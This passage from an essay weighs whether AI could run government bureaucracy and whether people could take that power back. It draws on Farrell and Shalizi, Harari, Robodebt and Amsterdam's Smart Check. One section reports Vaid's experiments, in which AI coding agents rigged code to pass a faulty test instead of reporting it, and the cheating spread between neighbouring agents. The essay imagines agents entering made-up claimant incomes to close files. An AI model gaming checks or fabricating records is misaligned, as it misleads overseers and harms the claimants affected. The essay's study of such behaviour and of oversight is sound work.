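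They don't believe AI can replace bureaucracy wholesale, because officials constantly choose between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, the American Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. No calculation can settle how much of one is worth how much of the other. A language model will produce an answer if asked, but there is no agreed way to score it. They add that statistical models gain accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones, so a model may miss what is new about an unusual claim.

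The point about rare cases depends on how good the models are, and could become outdated as quickly as Harari's "idiot savants". The point about conflicting goals should last, but it shows only that AI can't make such choices neutrally. A government could still leave those choices to AI, and a political decision would then look like a technical result.

Farrell and Shalizi also expect office politics to survive. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, so officials have manipulated those figures. If leaders rely on AI summaries instead, officials can order their staff to write documents that produce flattering summaries. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy equipped with language models will be harder to control than its supporters hope and its critics fear.

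So they disagree with Harari about power and partly agree with him about understanding. Farrell has also argued, with Gopnik, Shalizi and others in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), that it is misconceived to see large models as primarily intelligent agents. That dispute matters less here than it seems to, because the grain market had no intentions, yet it hurt farmers and they couldn't explain what had happened to them.

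### One cheat among 256 agents

None of these writers has seen an administration of AI agents at work, but Vaid has tested how agents behave in large groups. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The agents were told to report any task they couldn't complete and not to rig their code to pass, which Vaid counted as cheating.

In each of 12 networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, cheating reached 30% where the honest agents kept quiet, but only 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

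Cheating neighbours might have something else in common, but smaller experiments with the same model support the view that agents learned from what they saw. In these, agents shared a record of their teammates' work:

| What agents could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
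| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread because about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat copied it.

Something similar could happen in a benefits office. If the software won't close a file until somebody enters the claimant's income, an agent that can't find the income might enter a guess. Other agents then read the closed file and start guessing too, until guessing becomes normal. An auditor who looked into one wrong refusal would find the false income but not the reason an agent had made it up, which would be in another claimant's file.

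That is speculation, because Vaid's agents wrote code, and every problem had a single faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, including the networks, which used only one model. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested separately, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The experiments had no equivalent of a law, a claimant with a lawyer, or a manager who can stop the work. Vaid also didn't compare the agents with people, and human officials copy each other's shortcuts too.

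The experiments also show that groups of agents are easier to study than ministries. Vaid could change one line in a record, run the same situation again and count the results. Still, language models read the suspicious code and confirmed which agents had cheated. Kulveit and colleagues predict that overseers of an AI-run state will depend on AI in this way.

### Whether people could take it back

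However much AI does, ministers and judges would keep their legal authority unless somebody changed the law. That authority matters in practice. Australia's government ended Robodebt's averaging, and an American judge let the Houston teachers take their case to trial. But in both cases someone had first described a problem in terms that people could understand. A minister who could learn about an AI system only from another AI system would be like Weber's absolute monarch, who knew only what his officials told him.

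Benefit claimants can help catch errors because they know things the administration doesn't. A claimant with a payslip can prove that a figure is wrong without understanding how the software produced it. No citizen has similar proof that a general rule, such as the limit on fine particles in the air, is wrong. Human understanding is therefore probably safest in individual cases with checkable facts, and most at risk in the design of general rules.

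The people in charge could also switch the system off, but Harari thinks this works only on a small scale. A company can shut down one faulty system, but nobody can shut down all the world's hospitals, schools and armies at once, any more than people could have stopped the Industrial Revolution.

A government usually needs to replace only one AI system at a time. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check and could go back to its caseworkers because it still had them. If an agency decides 500,000 claims a year and a caseworker can manage 1,000, it needs 500 caseworkers to do without the software. If it has kept only 50, nine out of ten claims will go undecided that year. It could switch to another company's AI, but it would still need people who knew the work well enough to tell whether the replacement was any better. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people stop learning skills once they expect AI to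 take over the work, so an agency may lose the ability to work without its AI years before it tries to.

Digital records are another advantage over the old offices. In Paris in 1794 nobody could prove which papers had gone missing, whereas an AI-run office could log every document it opened. Farrell and Shalizi think language models could bring together facts that large organisations hold without knowing it, such as paperwork in a Nebraska field office that makes sense only beside statistics from Florida. But the combined picture is a summary, so it leaves things out, and a search works best for people who already know what they are looking for.

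Finally, officials may want the system to be obscure. The people who hid the legal advice on Robodebt understood that advice, and a government that wanted to avoid blame could find an inscrutable model useful. A few insiders would still know what the administration was doing, so it would not have escaped human understanding. Courts could order them to testify, and investigators could look for their emails.

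Insiders can also lose track of what they have hidden. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Harari warns dictators that AI would be a subordinate more powerful than they are, which they could not control. A ruler who had silenced the press and replaced his officials with AI would have nobody to tell him that the figures were wrong.
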